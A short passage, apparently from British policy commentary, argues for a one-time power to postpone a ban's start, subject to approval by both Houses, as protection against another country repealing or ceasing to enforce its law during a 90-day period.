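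Each country would still run the risk that another repealed its law or stopped enforcing it during the 90 days. A power to postpone the start once, with the approval of both Houses, would protect Britain against that without letting a minister alone delay the ban.
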